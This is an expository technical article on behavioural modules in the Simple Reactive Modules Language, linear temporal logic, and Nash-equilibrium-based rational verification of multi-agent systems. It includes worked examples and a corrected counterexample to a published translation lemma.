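# Behavioural modules as constraints on strategies in multi-agent games, and their use in verifying AI agents

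## Background: agents as players, runs, and temporal logic

A behavioural module is a short program that states which moves an agent in a multi-agent system may make in each situation. An agent here is usually a piece of software, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents whose moves affect one another. The agent chooses among the permitted moves, normally in pursuit of some goal. Once every agent has a module, the system is a game with explicit rules, and whoever is responsible for it needs a way to check from the modules whether the agents together will behave acceptably.

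Questions of this kind belong to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves or refutes claims about what a program can do. Classical verification checks a program against a single specification written by its designer. *From model checking to equilibrium checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) argues that this approach suits multi-agent systems badly, because the agents often work for different people who have given them different goals, so no single specification covers the whole system. Najib (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the problem with high-frequency trading programs and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost over a trillion dollars within about half an hour and then largely recovered. Najib proposes treating such an event as a bug and looking for it with tools from both verification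 and game theory.

### Variables, rounds and runs

The models describe a situation using Boolean variables, each either true or false. A valuation gives every variable a truth value and is usually written as the set of variables that are true. With two variables x and y, there are four valuations: {x, y}, {x}, {y} and the empty set ∅. Exactly one agent controls each variable, and no other agent can set it. In each round, all agents set their variables simultaneously, knowing the earlier rounds but not each other's current choices. Together, their choices produce the next valuation. A run ρ is the resulting infinite sequence of valuations ρ[0], ρ[1], ρ[2], ….

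In a small example from Gutierrez and colleagues, agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y. The agents' rules have the following effect.

| Current valuation | Agent 1 may make x | Agent 2 may make y | Possible next valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | true or false | true | {x, y}, {y} |
| {x, y} | true or false | true or false | all four |
| {x} | false | false | ∅ |
| {y} | true | true | {x, y} |
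| ∅ | false | true or false | {y}, ∅ |

The last column is a transition system in tabular form. The standard mathematical version is a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, π), where S is a finite set of states, S₀ is the set of states in which the system may start, R is the set of permitted steps from one state to another, and π is the function that assigns a valuation to each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so that every run can continue indefinitely. The example has four states, two of them initial, and eight permitted steps.

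The sequence {x, y}, {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, ∅, … is a run of this system. No run can begin {y}, {x}, because {x, y} is the only valuation that can follow {y}. The sequence {x}, ∅, {y}, {x, y}, … takes only permitted steps, but it is not a run because {x} is not an initial valuation.

### Linear temporal logic

To say what counts as acceptable behaviour one needs a language for properties of whole runs. The standard choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed as a specification language for programs. It adds two operators, X ("next") and U ("until"), to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (implies) and ↔ (if and only if). The notation (ρ, t) ⊨ φ means that formula φ is true at round t of run ρ. A variable x is true at round t when x ∈ ρ[t], the connectives work as usual, and the two new clauses are:

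- (ρ, t) ⊨ Xφ exactly when (ρ, t+1) ⊨ φ.
- (ρ, t) ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is a round t′ ≥ t with (ρ, t′) ⊨ ψ, and (ρ, t″) ⊨ φ for every t″ with t ≤ t″ < t′.

Fφ ("eventually φ") abbreviates ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is the formula that is always true, and Gφ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at round 0. All the runs below follow the rules of the two-agent example.

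| Formula | Plain reading | A run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| X x | x is true in the next round | {y}, {x, y}, {x}, ∅, … |
| F(¬x ∧ ¬y) | now or later, both are false | {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, … |
| G y | y is true now and in every later round | {x, y}, {x, y}, {x, y}, … |
| x U (¬x ∧ ¬y) | at some point both are false, and x is true in every round before that | {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, … |

The operators F, G and U cover the present round as well as later ones. A formula with no temporal operator, such as x ∧ y, concerns only round 0. Operators can also be combined. GFφ is true when φ holds infinitely often, and FGφ is true when φ holds in every round from some point on. On the run that repeats {y}, {x, y}, {x}, ∅ forever, GF x is true and FG x is false.

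### Safety and liveness

Some requirements forbid an event and others demand one. "The plane never crashes", G¬crash, is of the first kind. "Every request eventually receives a response", G(request → F response), is of the second. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states:

- P is a safety property when every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Something bad has happened at an identifiable point and nothing later repairs it.
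- P is a liveness property when every finite sequence has at least one continuation that lies in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good event can still occur.

Mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, is a safety property. Freedom from starvation, the requirement that a process makes progress infinitely often, is a liveness property. Many requirements are neither. For example, "E₁ until E₂" combines a safety part (nothing other than E₁ happens before E₂) with a liveness part (E₂ eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

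A finite log of a system's behaviour can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property, since some continuation of the log would always satisfy the liveness property. Rules that list the permitted next moves for each situation, like those in the first table, define a safety property, because a run that breaks them does so at a particular round. Such rules cannot capture "y is true infinitely often" exactly. They can only impose something stricter, for instance that y is true at least once in every three rounds.

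### Model checking

Model checking is the most successful method of verification with temporal logic. A model checker is a program that determines whether every run of a finite transition system from an initial state satisfies a given formula. If some run does not, most practical tools print one such run as a counterexample.

In the two-agent example, the formula G((x ∧ ¬y) → X(¬x ∧ ¬y)) means that whenever x alone is true, both variables are false in the next round. It holds on every run because {x} has ∅ as its only successor. The formula GF y does not hold on every run, because agent 2 may leave y false forever once the system has reached ∅. The run {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, … is a counterexample.

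Whether this failure matters depends on what agent 2 wants. The rules also let agent 2 keep y true in every round, whatever agent 1 does. If it wants y to be true infinitely often, it can easily ensure this and has no reason to take part in the counterexample. Gutierrez and colleagues argue from this point that a system may have runs that are possible in principle but would never arise if agents chose sensibly, and that ordinary model checking treats those runs the same as the rest. The alternative they develop, rational verification, examines only the runs that agents could produce while pursuing their goals, so it needs an account of how agents choose.

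### Strategies as machines

A strategy is a complete plan for one agent. In its most general form, it is a function from histories, the finite sequences of valuations so far, to the agent's next choice. There are infinitely many histories, so such a function cannot be given to an algorithm as a list. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2014), in *Iterated Boolean Games*, therefore use finite-state machines with output. A machine strategy for agent i is a tuple σᵢ = (Qᵢ, qᵢ⁰, δᵢ, τᵢ), where Qᵢ is a finite set of internal states, qᵢ⁰ is the initial state, δᵢ maps the current internal state and the current valuation to the next internal state, and τᵢ maps each internal state to the agent's choice.

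Suppose agent 1 starts with x false and then copies the value y had in the previous round, while agent 2 starts with y true and then sets y to the opposite of the previous x. Each agent can do this with two internal states, one per output. Round 0 is {y}. In round 1, agent 1 copies the true y and agent 2 reverses the false x, which gives {x, y}. Round 2 is {x}, round 3 is ∅, and round 4 is {y} again, with both machines back in their initial states. The run repeats these four valuations forever, and every step satisfies the rules in the first table.

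A strategy profile is one strategy for each agent, σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ). A profile of deterministic strategies yields exactly one run, ρ(σ), because the initial internal states determine the first valuation, and the internal states and valuation at each step determine those at the next. Since the machines have finitely many joint states, the run eventually enters a loop.

Finite machines cannot generate every run. For example, no profile of machines can generate a run that alternates ever longer blocks (a, b, aa, bb, aaa, bbb and so on), because this would take unbounded counting. This limitation does not matter here, because whenever some run satisfies an LTL formula, there is a profile of machine strategies whose run satisfies it too. The assumption that each machine receives the other agents' choices completely and correctly is more questionable, and Gutierrez and colleagues concede that it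 is too strong for many settings.

### Goals and Nash equilibrium

Each agent i has a goal γᵢ, which is an LTL formula. The agent prefers any run that satisfies γᵢ to any run that does not, and is indifferent otherwise; there are no degrees of success. A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium when no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. With goals of this all-or-nothing kind the definition comes down to a condition on each agent i:

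ρ(σ) ⊨ γᵢ, or else ρ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ⊭ γᵢ for every strategy σ′ᵢ of agent i,

where (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) is the profile σ with agent i's strategy replaced by σ′ᵢ. An agent that already has what it wants never deviates. An agent that does not must be unable to get it alone. The definition comes with the standard game-theoretic assumptions that all agents know the rules and one another's goals, and that all of them act rationally.

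An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone. In an example from *Iterated Boolean Games*, agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both may set their variables freely in every round. Agent 1 wants both variables to be true infinitely often, GF(p ∧ q), and agent 2 wants both to be false infinitely often, GF(¬p ∧ ¬q). If agent 1 always keeps p true and agent 2 always keeps q false, neither achieves its goal, and neither could do so by changing only its own strategy, so the profile is an equilibrium. If instead both agents set their variables to true in one round and false in the next, and keep alternating together, both achieve their goals, and this profile is also an equilibrium.

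Other games have no equilibrium at all. The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Najib writes it as a game with a single round in which agent 1 controls p and has the goal p ↔ q, while agent 2 controls q and has the goal ¬(p ↔ q). There are only four outcomes to try:

- At {p, q} the coins match, and agent 2 gains by making q false.
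- At {p} they differ, and agent 1 gains by making p false.
- At ∅ they match, and agent 2 gains by making q true.
- At {q} they differ, and agent 1 gains by making p true, which leads back to {p, q}.

Whatever the players choose, at least one of them would do better by changing strategy, so the game has no equilibrium in the deterministic ("pure") strategies used here. It would have an equilibrium in randomised ("mixed") strategies if the players could toss their coins, each showing heads half the time.

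Najib then repeats the game forever, with the goals GF(p ↔ q) and GF¬(p ↔ q). This version has an equilibrium in which agent 1 keeps p true and agent 2 alternates the value of q, so the coins match infinitely often and differ infinitely often. The copying and reversing strategies above also satisfy both goals, with x and y in place of p and q. An equilibrium exists here because one run can satisfy both goals. If agent 2's goal were the exact negation of agent 1's, FG¬(p ↔ q), there would be no equilibrium even in the repeated game, since either agent could predict and beat a fixed deterministic opponent.

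### What the checks cost

Papers in this field describe a problem's difficulty by its complexity class, which bounds the resources an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input grows. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size n. EXPTIME allows running time of the order of 2^p(n), where p is a polynomial, and 2EXPTIME allows 2^(2^p(n)). For n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

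LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. The known algorithms take time proportional to the size of the transition system times 2 to the power of the formula's length. This is tolerable for short formulas if the transition system is not too large, but it often is, because a system with n Boolean variables may have 2^n states. Thirty variables already allow more than a billion. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006), in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, showed how this affects ATL, a temporal logic about what groups of agents can bring about. With a fixed number of agents, checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time if the input lists every state explicitly, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the input is a short program that describes the same states.

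In games where agents set their variables freely, deciding whether a given profile of machines is a Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. Gutierrez and colleagues show in *Iterated Boolean Games* that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is harder, namely 2EXPTIME-complete. These are worst-case results, and particular systems can be much easier.

### Where the notation comes from

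The notation for modules began in hardware design. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999; first version 1996) introduced a language for describing systems that mix hardware and software. The language separates the variables a module controls from those its environment controls, has an initial round followed by update rounds, and uses guarded commands, each a condition paired with assignments. Model-checking tools such as MOCHA and PRISM adopted it. It also has non-Boolean variables, private variables, and rounds in which one component can wait for another's new value. Van der Hoek and colleagues removed these features to obtain the Simple Reactive Modules Language (SRML), in which all variables are Boolean and all agents move at once. They wanted to study model checking on the kind of compact description that real tools accept, and SRML had no goals or equilibria. Those came from iterated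 Boolean games, where every agent has an LTL goal but no rules restrict its moves. Gutierrez and colleagues considered iterated Boolean games rather abstract and some distance from real programming languages, and in 2017 they combined the two approaches in Reactive Modules games, where SRML modules supply the rules and temporal-logic formulas supply the goals.

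## What a behavioural module is

The table for the two-agent example lists the values that each agent may choose after each valuation. A behavioural module is a short text from which one can compute such a table. Its basic unit is the guarded command:

φ ⇝ x₁′ := ψ₁; … ; xₖ′ := ψₖ

The condition φ, or guard, is a propositional formula with no temporal operators. Each assignment after the arrow sets the next value of one variable. Here x₁′ stands for the value of x₁ after the command, and ψ₁ is a propositional formula evaluated under the current valuation. For example, x ∧ y ⇝ x′ := ⊥; y′ := ⊤, where ⊥ is the formula that is always false, means that when x and y are both true, the agent may make x false and keep y true in the next round. A command may assign to each variable at most once, so the order of the assignments does not matter.

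Gutierrez and colleagues define the SRML module of agent i as a triple mᵢ = (Φᵢ, Iᵢ, Uᵢ):

- Φᵢ is the finite set of variables that agent i controls.
- Iᵢ is a finite set of initial commands for round 0. Their guards are always ⊤, and they assign only the constants ⊤ and ⊥, because there is no earlier valuation to consult.
- Uᵢ is a finite set of update commands for all later rounds.

A command may assign values only to variables in Φᵢ, but the guards and right-hand sides of update commands may mention any variable in the system. An agent's permitted moves can therefore depend on what the others did in the previous round. Together, the agents' modules form an arena A = (N, Φ, m₁, …, mₙ), where N is the set of agents and the sets Φ₁, …, Φₙ divide Φ so that every variable belongs to exactly one agent.

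Van der Hoek and colleagues illustrate the notation with a module for a single variable:

```
module toggle controls x
init
  :: ⊤  ⇝ x′ := ⊤
  :: ⊤  ⇝ x′ := ⊥
update
  :: x  ⇝ x′ := ⊥
  :: ¬x ⇝ x′ := ⊤
```

The symbol :: only separates the commands. In round 0 the agent chooses whether x is true or false. In each later round exactly one of the two update guards is true, and its command reverses x. The agent has no further choices, so the module permits only two runs, one where x starts true and one where it starts false.

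### One round, step by step

Let v be the current valuation. The next round goes as follows for agent i.

1. Collect the update commands whose guards are true in v. These commands are enabled.
2. If there are none, the agent gets a default command, skip, which leaves all its variables as they are. Formally, skip has a guard of its own, the conjunction of the negations of all guards in Uᵢ, so it is enabled exactly when nothing else is.
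3. The agent picks one enabled command g.
4. The result for the agent's own variables is execᵢ(g, v) = (vᵢ \ ctr(g)) ∪ {xₗ : v ⊨ ψₗ}. Here vᵢ is the set of agent i's variables that are true in v, and ctr(g) is the set of variables to which g assigns a value. Variables outside ctr(g) keep their old values, and those inside it take the values of the formulas ψₗ.

All agents do this simultaneously from the same v, and the union of their results is the next valuation. Round 0 works the same way, with initial commands in place of update commands and the empty valuation ∅ in place of v. A variable that the chosen initial command does not mention therefore starts false.

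The default in step 2 means an agent always has a move. Alur and Henzinger prove the corresponding result for the parent language, which is that every finite beginning of a run can be continued, so no system of modules can deadlock. A modeller has to represent a deadlock as a state whose only successor is itself.

Step 4 can easily cause mistakes when writing a module. If an agent controls x and z, the command ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ⊤ keeps z at its current value rather than letting the agent choose it. To let the agent choose z as well, the module must contain a separate command for each permitted combination of values.

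### The two-agent arena in full

These are the commands for the two-agent example. Commands a1 to a5 belong to agent 1, which controls x, and b1 to b4 belong to agent 2, which controls y.

| Label | Command | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ⊤ | round 0 |
| a2 | ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ⊥ | round 0 |
| a3 | x ∧ y ⇝ x′ := ⊤ | later rounds |
| a4 | y ⇝ x′ := ¬x | later rounds |
| a5 | x ⇝ x′ := y | later rounds |
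| b1 | ⊤ ⇝ y′ := ⊤ | round 0 |
| b2 | x ↔ y ⇝ y′ := ⊤ | later rounds |
| b3 | x ∨ y ⇝ y′ := ¬x | later rounds |
| b4 | ⊤ ⇝ skip | later rounds |

In round 0 agent 1 may use a1 or a2, while agent 2 has only b1. The run therefore starts at {x, y} or at {y}.

At {x, y} all six update commands are enabled. Agent 1 can set x to true with a3 or a5, or to false with a4. Command a5 copies the value of y, which is true, and a4 reverses x. Agent 2 can leave y true with b2 or b4, or make it false with b3, which uses the old value of x rather than the one agent 1 is choosing at the same moment. The nine possible pairs of commands can produce any of the four valuations. If the agents pick a3 and b3, the next valuation is {x}.

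At {x} only a5 is enabled for agent 1, and it makes x false because y is false. Agent 2 may use b3 or b4, but y is false either way, so the next valuation must be ∅. (The article by Gutierrez and colleagues prints {x} as the result of a5 and b3 at this point. Its own definition and its diagram of the system both give ∅.)

At ∅, all three of agent 1's guards are false, so the default applies and x stays false. Agent 2 can make y true with b2 or leave it false with b4. At {y}, agent 1's only enabled command is a4, which makes x true. Both of agent 2's enabled commands, b3 and b4, leave y true, so the only successor of {y} is {x, y}.

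These calculations reproduce the eight permitted steps in the earlier table. They also show that two different texts can permit the same runs. For example, deleting a3 from agent 1's module would not change these runs, because a5 gives the same result wherever a3 is enabled.

### What a module permits, forbids and forces

A true guard allows an agent to choose a command but does not require it. At ∅, for example, agent 2 can choose b4 instead of b2 in every round. But an agent must always choose an enabled command, and waiting is not always an option. At {y}, agent 1's only enabled command is a4, so x must become true. For the same reason, an agent whose module is toggle must reverse x in every round. If all the enabled commands have the same result, the agent must bring about that result. A designer who wants the agent to be able to wait must include a skip command such as b4 in the module.

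A move is illegal when no enabled command produces it, since the notation has no way to list forbidden moves. Van der Hoek and colleagues use this to make two players take turns. One module controls a variable called turn and switches it between true and false every round. Each of player 1's commands that changes a variable has turn as its guard and changes only one variable. Player 1 also has a skip command that is always enabled. It can therefore change at most one of its variables when turn is true, and can only wait when turn is false.

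A larger example from Gutierrez and colleagues concerns three agents that share a resource and pass a token around a ring. An agent may use the resource only while it has the token. For agent i, the variable xᵢ means that it is using the resource, and yᵢ means that it is passing the token on. Agent 0 has three update commands:

- y₂ ∨ x₀ ⇝ x₀′ := ⊤ (start or continue to use the resource)
- y₂ ∨ x₀ ⇝ x₀′ := ⊥; y₀′ := ⊤ (stop, or decline to start, and pass the token on)
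- y₀ ⇝ y₀′ := ⊥ (finish passing)

Agents 1 and 2 have the same commands with the indices shifted around the ring, and at the start only y₂ is true. From {y₂}, agent 0 can bring about {x₀} or {y₀}. From {x₀}, it can stay there or move to {y₀}, where agent 1 has the corresponding choice. The six variables have 64 valuations, but the system can reach only six, each with exactly one variable true. Two agents can therefore never use the resource at the same time, whatever they want or choose.

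No single module guarantees this result. Agent 0's guards do not check whether agent 1 is using the resource, so agent 1's module has to keep agent 1 out. If agent 1 could set x₁ freely, both agents could use the resource at once, even if agent 0's module had no fault. A module restricts only its own agent's variables, so one has to check a requirement on several agents against the whole arena.

The ring modules also permit the run {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, {x₀}, …, in which agent 0 never gives up the resource. The modules cannot be rewritten, even with extra variables, so that agent 0 may stay for any finite number of rounds but must leave eventually. The number of valuations is always finite, so if stays of every finite length are legal, some legal stay lasts longer than the number of valuations, and some valuation must occur twice during it. Since the permitted steps depend only on the current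 valuation, the agents may repeat the steps between the two occurrences forever, and agent 0 never leaves.

Alur and Henzinger found the same limit in the parent language. They call a group of variables "lazy" if it may stay unchanged in every round, and they note that the rest of the system cannot force it to change. They require eventual action separately, through fairness conditions.

A module can set a deadline instead, such as the earlier requirement that y be true at least once in every three rounds:

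```
module deadline controls y, c
init
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y′ := ⊤; c′ := ⊥
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y′ := ⊥; c′ := ⊥
update
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y′ := ⊤; c′ := ⊥
  :: ¬c ⇝ y′ := ⊥; c′ := ¬y
```

The variable c becomes true when y has been false twice in a row. The second update command is then no longer enabled, and the agent has to make y true. The module needs c because guards refer only to the current valuation, and y alone does not distinguish the first false round from the second. Several such variables can form a binary counter, and each added variable roughly doubles the longest possible deadline. SRML has no private variables, so the other agents can observe c and respond to it.

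### Combining modules

A run is legal in an arena when, in every round, each agent's part of it follows from a command in that agent's module. For the parent language, Alur and Henzinger prove that composing modules works like intersecting sets. A sequence of valuations is possible for two modules together exactly when its restriction to each module's variables is possible for that module. The order of the modules therefore does not matter. If a designer removes moves from a module without adding any, the arena loses runs and gains none, so any formula that held on every run still does.

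Deleting a command does not always tighten a module, though, because the default may then apply. Suppose the designer removes a5 from agent 1's module. Agent 1 then has no enabled command at {x}, so x stays true by default. The step from {x} to {x} is now legal, whereas before the deletion x had to become false. A designer who edits a module should compare the permitted results before and after, not just the lists of commands.

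### The size of a module

Agents in iterated Boolean games choose the values of their variables freely, and a module that allows this needs exponentially many commands. Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, give the module for an agent with free control of x and y. It has four initial and four update commands, one of each kind for every combination of values. With k variables, the module needs 2^k commands of each kind, or 2,048 in total for ten variables. It cannot be shorter, because each enabled command leads to exactly one result from a given valuation, and the agent must be able to reach 2^k results.

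The remedy is to let one agent have several modules, as *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) does. In every round, the agent picks one enabled command from each of its modules. If each of ten variables has its own module, with two initial and two update commands, the agent has the same freedom with 40 commands in total.

An agent's modules can always be merged into one. The product m₁ ⊗ m₂ controls the variables of both modules. For every pair of commands g₁ from m₁ and g₂ from m₂, it contains a command whose guard is the conjunction of their guards and which carries out both lists of assignments. Merging brings back the exponential growth, so it is better to work with the separate modules where the method of analysis allows it, as the methods in the 2020 paper do.

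One must also write each module's default as an explicit command before forming the product. Suppose the only update command of one module is p ⇝ p′ := ⊥, while a second module lets the agent set q freely. When p is false, the first module falls back on its default and the agent can still change q. But every guard in the product contains p, so when p is false no command is enabled and the default freezes q as well. Adding the command ¬p ⇝ skip to the first module beforehand prevents this.

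Separate modules save space only where the choices are independent. The condition "exactly one of x and y is true" restricts the combination of values. If x and y belong to different modules, and each module allows its variable to be either true or false, the rules allow the agent to make both true. A single module for both variables can impose the restriction with two commands, one for each permitted combination.

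### Modules and transition systems

Every arena determines a Kripke structure with the same runs. Its states are valuations, and its steps are the results of the enabled commands. Valuations can serve as states because the available commands depend only on the current valuation. Gutierrez and colleagues show that this structure can be exponentially larger than the arena. For example, an arena of n toggle modules has 4n commands but 2^n possible valuations, because each agent chooses its first value freely.

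Gutierrez and colleagues also translate in the other direction, from a Kripke structure to a single module. The module has a new variable for each state, an initial command for each initial state and an update command for each permitted step. The guard of an update command is the variable of the current state. Its assignments make that variable false, make the variable of the next state true and give the original variables their values in the next state. For the transition system of the two-agent example, this gives six variables, two initial commands and eight update commands. The size of the module is linear in the size of the structure if one counts variables and commands, as Gutierrez and colleagues do. The full text is longer, since every command assigns values to many variables.

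Modules can thus describe the runs of any finite transition system, provided they may use additional variables. They need these variables when two states have the same valuation but different successors, like the first and second false rounds in the deadline module. However, the translation puts all variables into one module, as if a single agent controlled the whole system, so it loses the information about which agent can choose what.

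### What a module is not

A module determines which runs an agent can help to bring about, and the agent's goal determines which of those runs it prefers. Gutierrez and colleagues compare the arena to a game form, the game theorists' term for the rules of a game without the players' preferences. They attach different goals to the same ring modules, first that an agent has the token infinitely often and then that it is outside the shared resource infinitely often. Changing the goals affects how rational agents will behave, but not which runs are legal.

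A module usually leaves choices open, and the program that an agent runs has to settle them. The two are easy to confuse because SRML can express both. For example, the strategy "start with x false, then copy the previous value of y" is itself a small module, with the initial command ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ⊥ and the update command ⊤ ⇝ x′ := y. It is one way for agent 1 to play within the rules given by commands a1 to a5. Gutierrez and colleagues translate a machine strategy into a module with no choices left by adding a variable for each internal state and an update command for each transition of the machine.

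A module also covers more than the "protocol" in the input language of MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. Gao and colleagues describe an agent in this language as having variables, named actions, a protocol that lists the actions available in each state, and a separate "evolution" section that defines how each action changes the variables. To write toggle in this form, one could declare the actions "on" and "off". The protocol would offer only "off" when x is true and only "on" when x is false, and the evolution would make x true after "on" and false after "off". Because x can start with either value, the initial states declared for the whole system would allow both. The protocol therefore corresponds only to the guards, while a guarded command also includes the effect.

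Free control of several variables is just as cumbersome in MCMAS, where two variables require four actions and k variables require 2^k. Gao and colleagues avoid this by declaring a separate MCMAS agent for each variable. They then treat the agents for one player's variables as a single player by using a formula of Strategy Logic, an extension of LTL that can refer to strategies.

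## Writing a module as a temporal-logic formula

Modules are programs, whereas goals and requirements are temporal-logic formulas. To reason about both together, Gutierrez and colleagues translate each module m into an LTL formula TH(m), the "theory" of m, which should be true on exactly the runs that m allows. TH(A) is the corresponding formula for a whole arena A. To check whether a requirement φ holds on every legal run, one can test whether any sequence of valuations makes TH(A) ∧ ¬φ true. If none does, φ holds on every legal run.

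The construction is in Lemma 3 of the 2017 article. The formula printed in the accepted manuscript is too strong because it is false on some legal runs, but a small change fixes it.

### The parts of the formula

Since Xx gives the value of x in the next round, a formula that contains both x and Xx can compare two consecutive rounds. The translation for agent i uses four kinds of formula:

- UNCH(Ψ) is the conjunction of x ↔ Xx for every variable x in the set Ψ. It means that these variables keep their values. If Ψ is empty, the formula is simply ⊤.
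- INITᵢ(g) describes the result of an initial command g = ⊤ ⇝ x₁′ := b₁; … ; xₖ′ := bₖ. It is the conjunction of x₁ ↔ b₁, …, xₖ ↔ bₖ, and of x ↔ ⊥ for every variable x of agent i that g does not mention.
- UPDATEᵢ(g) describes the use of an update command g = φ ⇝ x₁′ := ψ₁; … ; xₖ′ := ψₖ. It is φ ∧ (ψ₁ ↔ Xx₁) ∧ … ∧ (ψₖ ↔ Xxₖ) ∧ UNCH(Φᵢ \ ctr(g)).
- The no-command case, which can be called NONEᵢ, is the conjunction of ¬guard(g) for every update command g, together with UNCH(Φᵢ).

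For example, agent 0 in the token ring has the command y₀ ⇝ y₀′ := ⊥. Its formula is y₀ ∧ (⊥ ↔ Xy₀) ∧ (x₀ ↔ Xx₀). This means that agent 0 is passing the token now, will not be passing it in the next round, and x₀ does not change.

Gutierrez and colleagues combine these formulas with an operator ⊕, which means "exactly one of the following is true":

- INITᵢ = ⊕ INITᵢ(g), over all initial commands g of agent i
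- UPDATEᵢ = NONEᵢ ∨ ⊕ UPDATEᵢ(g), over all update commands g of agent i
- TH(mᵢ) = INITᵢ ∧ G UPDATEᵢ
- TH(A) = TH(m₁) ∧ … ∧ TH(mₙ)

INITᵢ has no temporal operator, so it concerns only round 0. The G in front of UPDATEᵢ applies the update rules to every pair of consecutive rounds.

### Two translations

In the toggle module, the initial commands give x ↔ ⊤ and x ↔ ⊥. Exactly one of these is true whatever value x has, so INIT is always true and can be dropped. The update part has three components:

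- The command x ⇝ x′ := ⊥ gives x ∧ (⊥ ↔ Xx), which simplifies to x ∧ ¬Xx.
- The command ¬x ⇝ x′ := ⊤ gives ¬x ∧ (⊤ ↔ Xx), which simplifies to ¬x ∧ Xx.
- The no-command case requires both ¬x and ¬¬x, so it is never true.

The two command formulas cannot be true together, so "exactly one" means the same as "at least one" here. Their disjunction says that x and Xx have opposite values, and the whole module becomes

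TH(toggle) = G(x ↔ ¬Xx).

The no-command case matters in an example from *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), which describes EVE, a tool for analysing equilibria. In the example, several replica managers keep copies of the same data. Manager 1 controls a variable s₁, which is true when the manager is serving clients and false when it is "gossiping", or ready to exchange updates with other managers. While serving, it may continue or switch to gossiping. If it and at least one other manager are gossiping, it must return to serving in the next round. With two managers, its update commands amount to s₁ ⇝ s₁′ := ⊤, s₁ ⇝ s₁′ := ⊥ and ¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ⇝ s₁′ := ⊤.

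If manager 1 is gossiping alone, no command is enabled and s₁ stays false. The update part of its formula therefore simplifies to

G(¬s₁ → (Xs₁ ↔ ¬s₂)).

This formula restricts manager 1 only while it is gossiping, in which case it returns to serving if and only if manager 2 is also gossiping. The formula mentions s₂ but does not restrict how manager 2 sets it; manager 2's own module does that.

### What Lemma 3 claims

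By Lemma 3, a run ρ is legal in A if and only if ρ ⊨ TH(A). The lemma also shows that TH(A) has size polynomial in the size of A and is computable in polynomial time.

The formula's size is polynomial in the size of the module. Each command yields one formula, about as long as the command itself plus one term for every variable it leaves unchanged. Writing out ⊕ repeats these formulas, because for each command one must assert its formula and deny all the others. The number of copies is therefore the square of the number of commands, so ten commands require 100 copies.

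A transition system can grow much faster than the formula. Eight replica managers have a total of 24 update commands, but *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* reports 256 states and 6,561 permitted steps for the same system. Verification with the short formula still takes exponential work, but in analysing the formula rather than writing down the model.

### A legal run on which the formula is false

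The first claim fails for the formula as printed, and the two-agent arena with commands a1 to a5 and b1 to b4 is enough to show it. Gutierrez and colleagues themselves give {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, … as a run of this arena. Consider its first step, from {x, y} to {x}. Both variables are true now, and x is still true in the next round, so the formulas for agent 1's update commands have these values:

- UPDATE₁(a3) = (x ∧ y) ∧ (⊤ ↔ Xx) is true.
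- UPDATE₁(a4) = y ∧ (¬x ↔ Xx) is false, because ¬x is false and Xx is true.
- UPDATE₁(a5) = x ∧ (y ↔ Xx) is true.

Two of the three are true, so "exactly one" is false. NONE₁ is also false because some commands are enabled. UPDATE₁ is therefore false in round 0, and TH(A) is false on a legal run.

The same calculation for all eight permitted steps gives the following table. The arena diagram in the 2017 article labels the steps with the same commands.

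| Legal step | Agent 1's commands with this result | Agent 2's commands with this result | Printed update formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} → {x, y} | a3, a5 | b2, b4 | false |
| {x, y} → {x} | a3, a5 | b3 | false |
| {x, y} → {y} | a4 | b2, b4 | false |
| {x, y} → ∅ | a4 | b3 | true |
| {x} → ∅ | a5 | b3, b4 | false |
| {y} → {x, y} | a4 | b3, b4 | false |
| ∅ → {y} | none (default) | b2 | true |
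| ∅ → ∅ | none (default) | b4 | true |

Five of the eight legal steps make the printed formula TH(A) false. None of the other three starts from {x} or {y}, so a run that satisfies the formula can never visit either valuation. The arena has infinitely many legal runs, but only {x, y}, ∅, ∅, ∅, … satisfies the formula.

The operator ⊕ presumably reflects that an agent executes exactly one command in each round. But a run records only valuations, and two different commands can produce the same one, so both can fit the same step. The formula still works when two guards are true, as long as the commands have different results. For example, a replica manager that is serving clients has two enabled commands with the same guard, but they give s₁ different values, so exactly one of them fits any given step. The printed formula is also correct for toggle and for the token ring, since no agent there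 ever has two enabled commands with the same result. The error is easy to miss when the formula is tested only on such examples.

The printed formula is never true on an illegal run, because if exactly one command fits a step, at least one does. Its error is that it excludes some legal runs, which is dangerous for verification because a requirement can then seem to hold when it does not. For example, the legal run {x, y}, {x}, ∅, ∅, … violates the requirement G¬(x ∧ ¬y), "x is never true alone". The only run that satisfies the printed TH(A) does not violate it, so a check based on that formula would report that the requirement holds.

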